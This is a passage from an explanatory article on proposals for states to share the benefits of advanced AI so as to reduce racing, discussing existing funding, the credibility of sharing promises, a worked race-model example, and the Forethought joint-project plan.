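Existing programmes are much smaller than these proposals. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million of finance for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. In 2024 the United States announced $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, started with $400 million from governments, charities and companies. Together, the three would cover about half the cost of the billion-dollar training run estimated above.

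The UN's proposed $3 billion fund and China's new organisation in Shanghai have no announced funding yet. None of the funded programmes requires a government to restrain its AI developers in return for shared benefits. They are therefore not bargains of the kind O'Keefe describes, and can't show whether sharing reduces racing.

### Would anyone believe the promise?

A promise to share the gains from AI affects the race only if the likely loser believes it, and the record of similar promises isn't encouraging. Rich countries have a long-standing target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when it needed investors and before profits were close to the cap. The non-profit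 received a large shareholding instead, which partly preserved the promise.

A promise to share the prize does little for safety if the teams only partly believe it. In the race model's earlier example, each team valued its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 0.2, and the leader's safety was 0.25. Promising the loser a third of the prize raised that safety to 1 when both teams fully believed the promise. If both think there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, the expected payment is a sixth of the prize, or about 0.17. Winning is then worth 0.83 and losing 0.37, so the leader's safety rises only to about 0.36.

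The features that make sharing safe for the supplier also make the offer less convincing to the recipient. A hosted service can stop the day after an election or a trade dispute, as foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models found in June 2026. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that depends on foreign AI could be pressured to change its policies and end up worse off than if it had never accepted the offer. Access that nobody can revoke is more convincing, but the recipient can use it to race.

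Members can partly protect themselves by receiving benefits from the start, as Intelsat's members did, instead of waiting for a final payout. They can also hold something the leader needs. The Netherlands, for example, could stop supplying chipmaking machines, which gives it more influence than any European country had over Intelsat. That influence could end once the leader had enough chips, or had AI that could help it make its own. Forethought leaves open whether any enforcement could survive one member gaining a decisive advantage, which is when the promise to share benefits would matter most.

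### Governments that want military advantage

Intelsat's shared network carried telephone calls and television, and armed forces built their own classified satellites, so Intelsat never had to settle who would control the military technology. Because the same AGI model could plan a marketing campaign or a war, governments would find it much harder to share the civilian capabilities while keeping the military ones to themselves.

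States racing to build advanced AI might still agree to share its benefits if they thought they could lose. AI Prospects argues that no state can be confident of winning, because each is unsure what its rivals have and whether a technical lead would bring victory. But governments tend to be optimistic. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and Washington gives itself a 70% chance of winning it while Beijing gives itself 50%. Washington won't accept less than 70 and Beijing won't accept less than 50, which adds up to 120, so no division will satisfy both.

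Now suppose both also believe that racing carries a 30% risk of a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone, and that a joint project would avoid it. Racing is then worth 49 to Washington and 35 to Beijing, which leaves 16 to divide between them. A shared project becomes possible even though both remain too optimistic. Proposals for joint development, like a mutual pause, therefore depend on whether leaders take the danger seriously. The calculation also assumes that each side cares only about its own share. A government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival gains nothing from a bargain in which both do equally well.

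Under the Forethought plan, if China stopped frontier training but stayed outside the project, it would receive about 1% of the equity, most of it because of its population. It could join and buy more, but even if it bought the entire 23% set aside for later investors, it would have too few votes to block a major decision.

The plan would also promise countries in good standing that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. This promise would address Beijing's fears more directly than dividends could. But China wouldn't be a founder, so it would have no kill switch to use if someone broke the promise.
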